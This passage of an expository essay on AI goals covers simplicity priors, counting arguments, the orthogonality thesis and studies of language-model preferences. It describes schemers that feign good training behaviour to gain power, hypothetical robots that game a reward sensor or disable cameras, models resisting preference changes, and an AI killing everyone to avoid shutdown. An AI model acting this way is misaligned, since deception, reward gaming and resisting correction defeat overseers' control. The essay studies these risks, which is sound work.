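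Defenders of Solomonoff's method reply that the choice of language stops mattering as evidence accumulates, because all versions of the prior eventually make the same predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that even a short sequence causes little trouble if we first give the program a lot of existing knowledge. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) is more cautious, because similar weights do not guarantee identical predictions.

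This reply is weaker for goals. We infer a robot's goal from its behaviour, and years of behaviour in an office without a vase may not show how the robot would treat one. When the first vase arrives, the prediction still depends on the choice of language, and we may learn that it was wrong only when the robot breaks the vase. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose its actions. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from some action may never try it, and so may never get the evidence that would correct its belief.

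One could require the formal language to be a natural one, such as one with a short interpreter in some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of simplicity often agree in practice. This is somewhat reassuring, though the agreement could have many explanations.

Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, rejects description length even as a guide for learning. He prefers rules with high "weakness", meaning those an agent can use to complete many different tasks. In his experiments, choosing rules by weakness worked much better than choosing the shortest ones. His proof that short descriptions are neither necessary nor sufficient for the best performance depends on his own model of learning, in which only the world interprets the agent's program. But if he is right, even the argument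 from successful prediction gives little support for preferring short goals.

### Do human values have a long description?

The best-known claim about the length of a particular goal concerns human values. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value* (2016), considers an AI that has to do the right things without looking any further at humans once its programmers have finished it. He claims that its utility function would have to contain a large amount of data. The argument has four premises:

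- People care about many different things.
- No short rule generates all of them.
- A goal that leaves some of them out can lead to outcomes that people would find unacceptable.
- The AI can't fill the gaps later by learning from people.

A short program can have a complicated output, so the variety of things people care about doesn't settle how long a description of their goals must be. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, an older entry on the same subject, accepts that simple rules such as a desire to survive account for many human choices, but says they don't account for everything. Nobody can prove this by computing K, so the evidence is indirect. Philosophers have proposed short rules for centuries, and each has had consequences that most people reject. Evolution and culture also didn't build people around an explicit goal, so it would be a coincidence if a short formula fitted them exactly.

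The premise about omissions, known as the fragility of value, is a separate claim. The LessWrong entry compares it to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect the caller to someone 90% similar to their friend. In the entry's other example, a future with everything people value except novelty might consist of one perfect experience repeated forever.

The example is more convincing than the phone number, because every digit of a phone number is essential, while a goal could take a million bits to state exactly and still have a good approximation of a thousand bits. If the office robot's designers forget the vase, the loss is limited to the vase. An omission does more damage when the agent can change a great deal and gains something by sacrificing what the goal leaves out. Fragility therefore depends on the agent's power and on which details are missing,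 as well as on the length of the full description.

### Stating a goal and pointing at it

The argument depends heavily on the premise that the AI can't learn from people. "Leave the office as its owner would want it" is a short instruction for a robot that already has a good model of the owner. The relevant measure is then conditional complexity, K(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y includes detailed knowledge of people, a short program may be enough to point to a goal that would be very long to state outright. Yudkowsky's entry allows for this, since it rules out only a simple solution that is also ["non-meta"](*Complexity of value*).

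Carlsmith applies the same distinction to neural networks. He assumes, conservatively, that a network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour) uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters. But any advanced system will need the concept of honesty to understand people, whatever its own goal is. Making honesty its goal therefore takes only the extra parameters needed to refer to a concept it already has.

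Pointing at a concept could take very few parameters. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts, each can have a different 50-bit label, so an efficient labeling system needs at most 50 bits per concept on average. At one parameter per bit, that is at most one twenty-billionth of the network. Carlsmith also considers a system in which simpler concepts get shorter labels. In his example, "pleasure" is number 15, which takes 4 binary digits, and "wabi-sabi", the Japanese appreciation of imperfect beauty, is number 125,355, which takes 17.

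Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training would favour simple goals. The reason Carlsmith finds most convincing is that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, and 50 parameters out of a trillion hardly matter. But if training picked goals with probabilities proportional to 2^(−length), a goal 50 bits shorter would be about a quadrillion times as likely.

### Counting the goals that fit the training

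LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concludes that "a random AGI" is very unlikely to share human values because they have a long description. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with broad abilities like a person's. But developers train an AI rather than drawing its goal at random, and training rules out goals that lead to poor performance. People use counting arguments to try to show that too many unwanted goals remain.

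If training shows an agent the correct verdict on 20 of the 64 possible three-step histories, 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) pass-or-fail goals agree with all 20 verdicts. Only one of these is the intended goal, so if training were equally likely to produce any of them, it would almost never produce the intended one.

Carlsmith's version concerns "schemers", systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't a schemer has to have a fairly specific goal, such as gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips, staples or happy people as possible in the long run, because any of these goals could give it a reason to do well in training now. There seem to be many more goals of this second kind, so training will probably produce a schemer.

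Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this strict argument, because training may select for one type of system over another. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican one. Large ratios can also be misleading. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, but each step of training could halve the set of candidates, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

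He gives more weight to a "hazy" argument that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious attention unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it. He estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a system trained by standard methods that is somewhat better than people, understands its situation and pursues coherent goals.

### The objection to counting

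Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers. Almost every function that gives the right answers to the 992 problems gives wrong answers to nearly all the others, yet the network learned to add.

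Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that get the training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passes close to such networks but ends at one that works on new examples.

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A die has six faces, but if we treated every orientation in space as equally likely, we would expect it to come to rest on a corner. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses the example of Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random on the circle,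 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random within the circle.

Goal languages produce the same effect. Suppose that a robot has learned to deliver coffee in empty offices and now enters one with a vase, a lamp and a plant. It may protect or ignore each object, so eight goals fit its training. Here are three languages for them:

- In *Itemised*, a goal has three bits, one for each object.
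- In *Careful*, the single bit 0 means "protect everything", and 1 introduces a three-bit list like the one in *Itemised*.
- In *Careless*, the single bit 0 means "ignore everything", and 1 introduces the list.

If we give each expression a weight of 2^(−length), the totals are:

| Goal | *Itemised* | *Careful* | *Careless* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect all three objects | 2/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 |
| Ignore all three objects | 2/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 |
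| Protect some and ignore others (six goals) | 12/16 | 6/16 | 6/16 |

*Itemised* gives seven-eighths of the weight to goals that put something at risk, while *Careful* gives more than half to the one goal that puts nothing at risk. The length of each goal differs by at most two bits between the two languages, but they support opposite claims about "most goals". With 20 objects, the goal of protecting everything would get less than a millionth of the weight in *Itemised* and still just over half in *Careful*.

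### Counting programs instead of goals

Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay reply that a counting argument should count programs or settings of a network's parameters, not the functions they compute. In *Careful*, for example, eight of the 16 possible four-bit strings begin with 0. If the robot reads only the first bit of these strings, all eight mean "protect everything", and so does one of the strings that begin with 1. Counting strings therefore gives "protect everything" a share of 9/16, the same as weighting by length did. A simple goal leaves more bits free to vary, so more strings express it.

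Under this way of counting, networks should learn to add, because addition has a short program and many parameter settings implement it. This answers the comparison with addition but changes the argument, because the number of unwanted goals no longer matters much by itself. Someone who expects an unwanted goal has to show that such goals are easy for a network to represent. Another commenter asks what counting adds if simplicity determines how goals are weighted.

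Belrose and Pope object that calling a goal simple may only be another way of calling it likely. Simplicity can help predict the result of training only if we measure it independently of likelihood. Carlsmith cites experiments in which small networks with random parameters tended to compute functions that were simple by a practical measure of compressibility. But Belrose would be "shocked" if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Results for functions with a single output are also weak evidence about which goals would be simple for a large system.

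A strong preference for simplicity would have strange consequences too. In Carlsmith's example, if "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a system might end up with it even though its training focused on gold coins. He doubts this would happen, and expects goals to have some connection with what mattered in training.

An experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion of the essay, gives more direct evidence. An agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went right. But when the researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the agent learned to go to the coin. The agent had first learned a simple unintended goal, and a few varied examples were enough to replace it with the intended one, although countless stranger goals still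 fitted the training. This result fits a preference for simple goals much better than a random choice among all the goals that fitted the training.

In the discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argues that friendly goals will get little weight in almost any division of the space of possible goals, unless someone deliberately builds in a lot of specific information. The author replies that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces animals with legs. Training data also contains a lot of specific information about what people want. So a count can be a reason to check for unwanted goals, but whether a system has them depends mostly on its training. Belrose and Pope put the chance that future systems spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less, far below Carlsmith's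 figure, although his has more conditions attached.

### Predicting motives from what training selects

A more recent approach, the "behavioral selection model", starts from the training process instead of a space of goals. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed it in December 2025. The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the model concerns "cognitive patterns", meaning whatever inside a system drives its actions. The model uses a causal diagram to trace how a pattern's actions in training affect whether it still has influence once the system is in use. Under this model, the most likely patterns are those that do most to preserve their own influence.

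Suppose that developers train many versions of the office robot and keep the one with the most deliveries, as counted by a sensor on the office door. Three kinds of motive would do well:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants to be selected, or wants something that leads directly to selection, such as a high count on the sensor.
- A *schemer* wants something else in the long run, and delivers coffee because being selected will give it the power to get it.
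- A *kludge* has a collection of habits and narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as heading for the smell of coffee and then for the office door.

At their best, all three behave the same way during training, but they may behave differently later. The fitness-seeker may stop fetching coffee if it discovers that it can trigger the sensor by waving at it. The schemer may disable the cameras that watch it. The kludge may get stuck when someone moves the coffee machine.

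The model therefore rules out motives that training would remove, but it doesn't distinguish between motives that training rewards equally. We again need to weight those motives, for example by how easily a network can represent each one. Still, this is a smaller question than how to weight every possible goal, and developers can change the answer by changing what they reward.

The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out the effect of a system's own reflection on its motives, which might be the main influence. The model also leaves out culture, which explains much of what people want today better than natural selection among their ancestors does. AI systems that can remember, communicate with each other and influence their own learning may likewise acquire new motives after training ends.

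## Does intelligence restrict which goals an agent can have?

Any weighting of goals by length gives each goal on the list some chance, however small. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence rules out almost none of these goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that more or less every point on it represents a possible agent. One such agent is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Many people suspect instead that intelligence does rule some goals out, because a clever enough agent would notice that collecting paperclips, for example, is pointless.

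Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He adds some caveats to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that it would be easy to give an agent a particular goal.

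### How strong is the claim?

In Bostrom's version, a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, adds a stronger version, in which an intelligent agent with a given goal faces no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it.

Arbital illustrates this with aliens who offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble planning for this, and we would remember to grow food and do research. On the stronger version, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we would for the money. That version would be false if, for example, the agent could keep wanting paperclips only by being unable to think clearly about itself. A goal that is hard for everyone doesn't count against the thesis. For example, we would also fail if the aliens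 paid us to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

People also use the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated in the systems that companies build. This empirical claim is probably false. Suppose a survey of a thousand office robots found that the best planners all protected vases. The likely reason would be that customers who pay for good planners also own vases. An engineer could still reverse the sign of the best robot's penalty for breaking vases, so the survey would not be evidence that a highly intelligent robot can't have the goal of breaking them.

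The opposite mistake is to argue that intelligent agents with dangerous goals can exist, and then treat this as evidence that such goals are likely. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this move exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair, since how often a goal occurs depends on how people build and train agents.

Even some people who worry about AI doubt the claim about efficiency. According to Arbital, the researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can survive in a powerful agent that examines and retrains itself. The retraining might work only for goals about the agent's own sense data, because those are the easiest to check. In the discussion below the entry, he says "human values" are more likely to be ruled out than paperclips, so it could be bad news if the thesis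 is false. He and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the thesis requires. Yudkowsky would count it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated.

### Exceptions to the thesis

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but says that it is false if we take it literally. His most technical counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, and simple enough for a program to list, there is a true statement that the axioms can't prove. Suppose the agent can prove whatever follows from one set of axioms, and a more intelligent version could use a stronger set.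 The agent can't hope to prove its target without the stronger axioms or others beyond them. But each time it becomes more intelligent, its target changes to the Gödel statement of a still more intelligent being.

Other, less exotic exceptions include goals such as "I want to be much less efficient". An intelligent agent might have this goal for a moment, but it is hard to see how an agent with it would have become intelligent.

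An agent can have a goal that it can't achieve, so an impossible goal isn't automatically an exception. Armstrong's example is an agent that wants to disprove a basic rule of classical logic by using classical logic. It would soon realise that it has to find a contradiction in logic, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do.

Some goals are too long to fit in a small agent's memory. A controller with 40 bits of memory cannot store most goals that sort three-step histories into pass and fail, even if it uses all 40 bits for the goal and none for planning. More memory solves this problem, so the limit applies mainly to agents at the unintelligent end of Bostrom's graph. Armstrong also excludes goals that take the agent twenty years to check.

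An agent's design can restrict its goals even when the agent is very capable. AIXI-tl is a version of AIXI made computable by limiting the running time and length of the programs it considers. According to Arbital, it can value only direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. An AIXI-tl office robot could want its sensor to register a coffee delivery, but engineers couldn't easily make it want the coffee to arrive. This doesn't refute the thesis, which requires only that each goal have some suitable design.

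Armstrong's restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong begins with agents that are possible in theory. AIXI is at least as good as any other agent at collecting reward, up to a finite constant, whichever reward it is given. If we can measure progress towards a goal, we can convert the measurement into a reward for AIXI. No real computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent like it designing a smaller one that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible.

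This thought experiment doesn't show that the smaller agent would pursue its goal well, since even the best possible pursuer of a goal might be a poor one. Armstrong replies that if no efficient agent could have goal G, then a rich human society that badly wanted G couldn't achieve it either, because the society would itself be such an agent. That is absurd if G is making paperclips, and nearly as absurd if G is an arbitrary table of 64 verdicts, since people could look up which histories pass.

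AIXI pursues a reward signal instead of whatever the signal measures, which weakens the argument based on it. The argument based on human society also avoids this problem, because a society can want the thing itself, such as coffee.

Armstrong then argues that anyone who could build human-level artificial intelligence could give it a very broad range of goals. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, and people's goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers. Designers could extend the range by turning instrumental goals into final ones. People with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task, with no loss of intelligence. Armstrong suggests building the gunman and the victim into one system, in which one component monitors progress towards the goal G and punishes or erases the other if there isn't enough.

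The argument from human goals is strong if brain copies are possible. The built-in gunman argument is less convincing, because the threatened component still wants only to survive. It pursues G while the threat works, and has a reason to disable the monitor. Armstrong replies that a humanlike component would soon adopt the imposed goal, as some hostages come to side with their captors. That may be true of people, but it needn't be true of other minds.

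The last step concerns superintelligences that people build, either directly or through a series of improving machines. The process of improvement might push them all towards a few goals, which Armstrong calls convergence. He quotes an online commenter who questioned this idea by asking how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Designers who want G would try to prevent convergence, and so would a self-improving machine with goal G. Convergence would have to happen despite the efforts of all of them, including those who expected it.

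He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An ordinary AI with goal G could ask the Oracle about each available plan and choose the one that best achieves G. Together, they would act as a superintelligence with goal G.

Whether this works depends on what the AI asks the Oracle. If a plan consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, there are about a trillion possible plans, and asking about all of them at one question per second would take about 35,000 years. The AI could instead ask which plan would do most for G, but then the Oracle would be doing the search, and a believer in convergence might deny that it could do this for every G. Armstrong's best reply is that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its actions and pick the best. It would be strange if this general skill worked only for certain goals.

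Designers may still fail to produce the goals they aim for, but accidental failures are more likely to widen the variety of goals than to narrow it, so they don't support convergence. Armstrong accepts that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents we could build. An earlier draft, also called *General purpose intelligence*, made the stronger claim that people could build human-level AI "with any goal". The published version replaces this with "an extremely broad spectrum of goals".

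The reader of the draft who wanted a weaker thesis called it "upscalability", the claim that any possible agent could have a much more intelligent counterpart with the same goal. This claim avoids the question of which goals an agent can have at all, and it is easier to support. For example, if a robot plans by searching through possible routes, a faster computer will let it find better routes for the same goal formula. Upscalability is enough to support many warnings about AI, since people with harmful goals already exist. But it can't hold without limit if physics sets a maximum for intelligence. It also assumes that we can tell when a simple agent and a sophisticated one have the same goal, which some critics dispute.

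### Intelligence as success at any goal

One well-known definition of intelligence has a variety of goals built into it. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure gives an agent with policy π the score

Υ(π) = the sum of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) over all environments μ.

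Here V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a program can simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1.

The environment supplies the reward along with the agent's observations, so two otherwise identical offices are different environments if one rewards deliveries and the other rewards broken vases. Suppose we test robots in only these two environments, with equal weight. A robot that always delivers the coffee and never touches the vase scores 1 in the first and 0 in the second, for an average of 0.5. A robot that tries both actions and then repeats whichever was rewarded might score 0.9 in each, so it counts as more intelligent.

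The test supplies the goal, and an agent must pursue whatever goal it receives to score highly. The measure doesn't account for any goal of the agent's own, so it can't be used to test the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant paperclip maximiser, for example, would score badly unless it expected to get more paperclips by collecting rewards.

The universal intelligence measure is also hard to apply. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, so a program can approach the true score but may never reach it. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify how those environments are weighted. As with goals, the choice of language affects which environments count as simple.

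Some writers on AI apply a similar idea to a single machine, calling an agent "goal-complete" if it can take any goal as input and effectively steer the world towards it, much as a universal computer can run any program. Planners that read PDDL and policies that follow LTL formulas do this on a small scale. A goal-complete superintelligence would be strong evidence for the orthogonality thesis, although its own final goal might be to carry out instructions.

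Critics object that blind search would also count as goal-complete, since a machine that acts at random until it reaches the goal will eventually get there if the goal stays within reach. Defenders answer that such a machine doesn't steer "effectively", and that some universal computers are absurdly slow too. The comparison is limited, because we can say exactly whether a machine is a universal computer, however slow it is, but goal-completeness is a matter of degree, and nobody has defined how much steering is enough.

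A more technical objection relies on the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible functions to be optimised. The critics conclude that a superintelligence would do no better than a random machine on an average goal. But in these theorems the searcher learns how good an option is only by trying it, whereas a goal-complete agent can read its goal in advance. Suppose a robot has four plans with known results, and a goal accepts or rejects each result, so there are 16 possible goals. A random choice of plan succeeds half the time on average. A robot that reads the goal first succeeds for every goal except the one that rejects all four results. The theorems therefore don't rule out a planner that is good at almost any goal it can read, provided it can also predict what its actions will do.

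### Would an intelligent agent change its mind?

A philosophical objection to the thesis starts from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Its supporters argue that an intelligent agent would discover these truths, and that whoever fully understands them is moved to act on them. Some critics add that we shouldn't trust our ability to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser, because an agent thousands of times more capable than any person might well work out that some things aren't worth doing.

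The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If he was right, the objection fails, but Bostrom points out that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral knowledge does motivate, an agent could have stronger desires. It could also be excellent at planning while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning his life so that all his operations happen on Tuesdays.

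The objector can reply that a superintelligence needs to understand people, and so must understand morality too. Arbital answers that an agent can treat this as a factual matter, predicting what people will call wrong and how they will react just as it predicts the weather. "Which plan leads to the most paperclips?" is also a factual question. To defend the objection, someone would have to find a factual question that an agent answers less well because moral truths don't motivate it.

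The argument that a superintelligence could have any goal doesn't imply that one could believe 2 + 2 = 5, though a sceptic may suspect it does. An agent that adds wrongly will order the wrong amount of wire, whatever it is trying to make, but an unusual goal doesn't have to cause any mistakes.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for "instrumental" intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. They object to its use in arguments that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Such arguments also need the premise that AI will escape human control, and they say that "intelligence" in that premise means general intelligence like that of people, who can think about their goals and revise them.

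Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. According to those who fear such a program, it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why its insights should stop there. An agent that can think about electricity and opponents is already thinking beyond its original task, so it would presumably question the task too.

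Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, but argues that it would judge any alternative by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and will usually keep its present goal. Similarly, the Go program can consider whether killing everyone is bad, but if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it will correctly conclude that it isn't.

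However, an agent can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts a new goal, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips for agreeing. The maximiser agrees because this leads to more paperclips. Bostrom writes that an agent might also change its goal to make its promises credible, or delete a part of the goal that isn't likely to be worth the storage it takes up.

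If an agent gave up making paperclips because ecosystems seemed worthier by some more basic measure, Häggström says that its real goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier aim". This defends the thesis, but only by treating any change of goal as evidence of a hidden goal that was there from the start. His reply is most convincing for agents that store an explicit goal and choose every action by it. People don't seem to work that way, since, as Häggström notes, they are often unclear about their final goals, if they have any. A trained neural network may be more like people than like such agents. Müller and Cannon could then be right that some intelligent agents revise their goals on reflection, but the thesis requires only that others don't. Häggström leaves the question of moral realism partly open.

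### Does learning more change what a goal means?

Another critic uses semiotics, the theory of signs, to argue against the thesis. On this view, an agent's goal is a symbol that gets its meaning from its relations to the agent's other symbols. A more intelligent agent has more symbols and connects them in more complicated ways. The critic concludes that a more intelligent agent's goal can't mean the same as a simple agent's, and that very intelligent agents can't have very simple goals.

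The critic's example is a program trained to find a yellow piece of cheese in a video-game maze. Suppose the maze then contains only white cheese. For a simple program, the goal involves nothing outside the game. A superintelligent program knows that the maze is software on someone's computer and that the cheese is a digital object in a much larger world, so it might try to get the yellow cheese by having a new maze made.

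One reply in the discussion of the critic's essay is that we can describe the simple and the sophisticated program from outside. If they rank the same situations in the same order, they have the same goal in the sense that matters to us, however differently they represent it. Another reply is that a utility function may ignore most of what an agent knows. A robot that learns the chemistry of coffee can still rank outcomes only by whether the cup reaches the office.

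The critic is right that the simple program's ranking doesn't cover options the program can't represent, such as commissioning a new maze. Several sophisticated goals match its ranking of everything inside the maze, so it isn't obvious which of them is the "same" goal. This is a real problem for upscalability but less of one for the orthogonality thesis, because each of those goals could still belong to some intelligent agent. The critic also can't say which way intelligence would push goals, and predicts only that agents with similar intelligence and surroundings will tend to have similar goals.

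### The preferences of language models

Large language models provide some evidence on whether goals vary with ability in practice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which outcome the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked repeatedly and in both orders, then recorded how often each outcome won.

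To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer looks for the averages and variances that best fit all the answers. If even the best ones fit badly, no utilities of this form describe the model well.

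More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would form cycles a quarter of the time. Larger models also assigned lotteries utilities closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

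In one test for instrumental goals, researchers used 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations, two final ones, and a stated probability of getting from each start to each end. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to where they led. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, which suggests that it depended on the models' knowledge of the world.

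Some of the preferences were disturbing. By combining answers about different numbers of lives, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When it chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, its answers fitted a hyperbolic curve rather than the constant discount factor of standard reinforcement learning. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out, as people's discounting often does.

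Most relevant to orthogonality, the models' utilities became more alike as their scores rose on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Larger models also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by force and less willing to have their preferences changed. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that intelligence and preferences were correlated among these models because developers train large models on much of the same text. If so, the models are like the thousand office robots, and an equally capable model trained on very different text might have different preferences. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in new situations. At least some of a model's preferences can therefore change after it has acquired its abilities.

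It is less clear that these preferences are goals. A forced choice between "A" and "B" leaves no answer for a model that has no preference or can't compare the options. If a model always chose the first option, testing both orders would make it look indifferent. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), the results of Mazeika and colleagues held up when they changed the form of the question, for example by translating it into seven languages or adding unrelated text. But the paper also finds that a model's preferences change with the context in which people deploy it. A single list of utilities may therefore describe a model in one role but not in another.

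Newer models give similarly consistent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices overall, and at least 88.9% for every model in each of the four areas. None of the seven was a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the strongest systems may differ. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. If a model consistently says it prefers one outcome but doesn't work harder to bring it about, the preference explains little of what it does.

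Models that rank options consistently may also be inconsistent about how much more one option is worth than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge how much a person would pay for various things. If the person would pay $8 for one mug and $5 for another, $3 should be just enough to compensate them for swapping the first mug for the second. The researchers conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but they are a reason to be cautious about figures like the ten American lives, which depend on the sizes of utilities as well as their order.

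Other studies compare the preferences models state with those implied by their choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two often differed, and in which a model's values looked coherent or incoherent depending on how researchers asked about them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

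## What behaviour reveals about a goal

The natural place to look for an agent's goal is in what it does. The trouble is that every possible behaviour fits some goal.

### A goal for every behaviour

Suppose a broken office robot spends its days turning on the spot. Call its policy π, and suppose that π gives one fixed action for each state. We can build a reward function from the policy itself:

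R(s, a) = +1 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise.

The robot earns 1 at every step, and no policy can earn more, so turning on the spot is optimal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot's total is 10. If it made one different move at the start and followed π from then on, it would get only 8.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that whatever an agent has done, some utility function ranks that whole history above all others. This is true of a robot that delivers coffee and of one that smashes every vase it finds. So we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it maximises some goal until we restrict which goals are allowed.

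In December 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used this point against "coherence arguments". According to these arguments, an advanced AI would avoid money pumps and similar traps, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore pursue some goal in the world and resist anyone who got in the way. Shah objected to the last step. Even someone who keeps paying to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple maximises a utility function that favours histories full of these swaps.

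Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, reduces Shah's argument to two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. He accepts the argument but thinks it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah, but both could be right because a force is weaker than a logical consequence. An agent that notices it is paying for circular swaps has a reason to stop, even if no theorem proves that it must.

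Another reply, from the online discussion of Shah's essay, is that training would eliminate a preference for going round in circles, because training usually rewards results. This is plausible, but as another participant answered, it adds a premise that the coherence argument lacked, that the agent cares about outcomes. The argument then depends on how people train AI systems, and much less on the theorems about utility.

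### Restricting what counts as a goal

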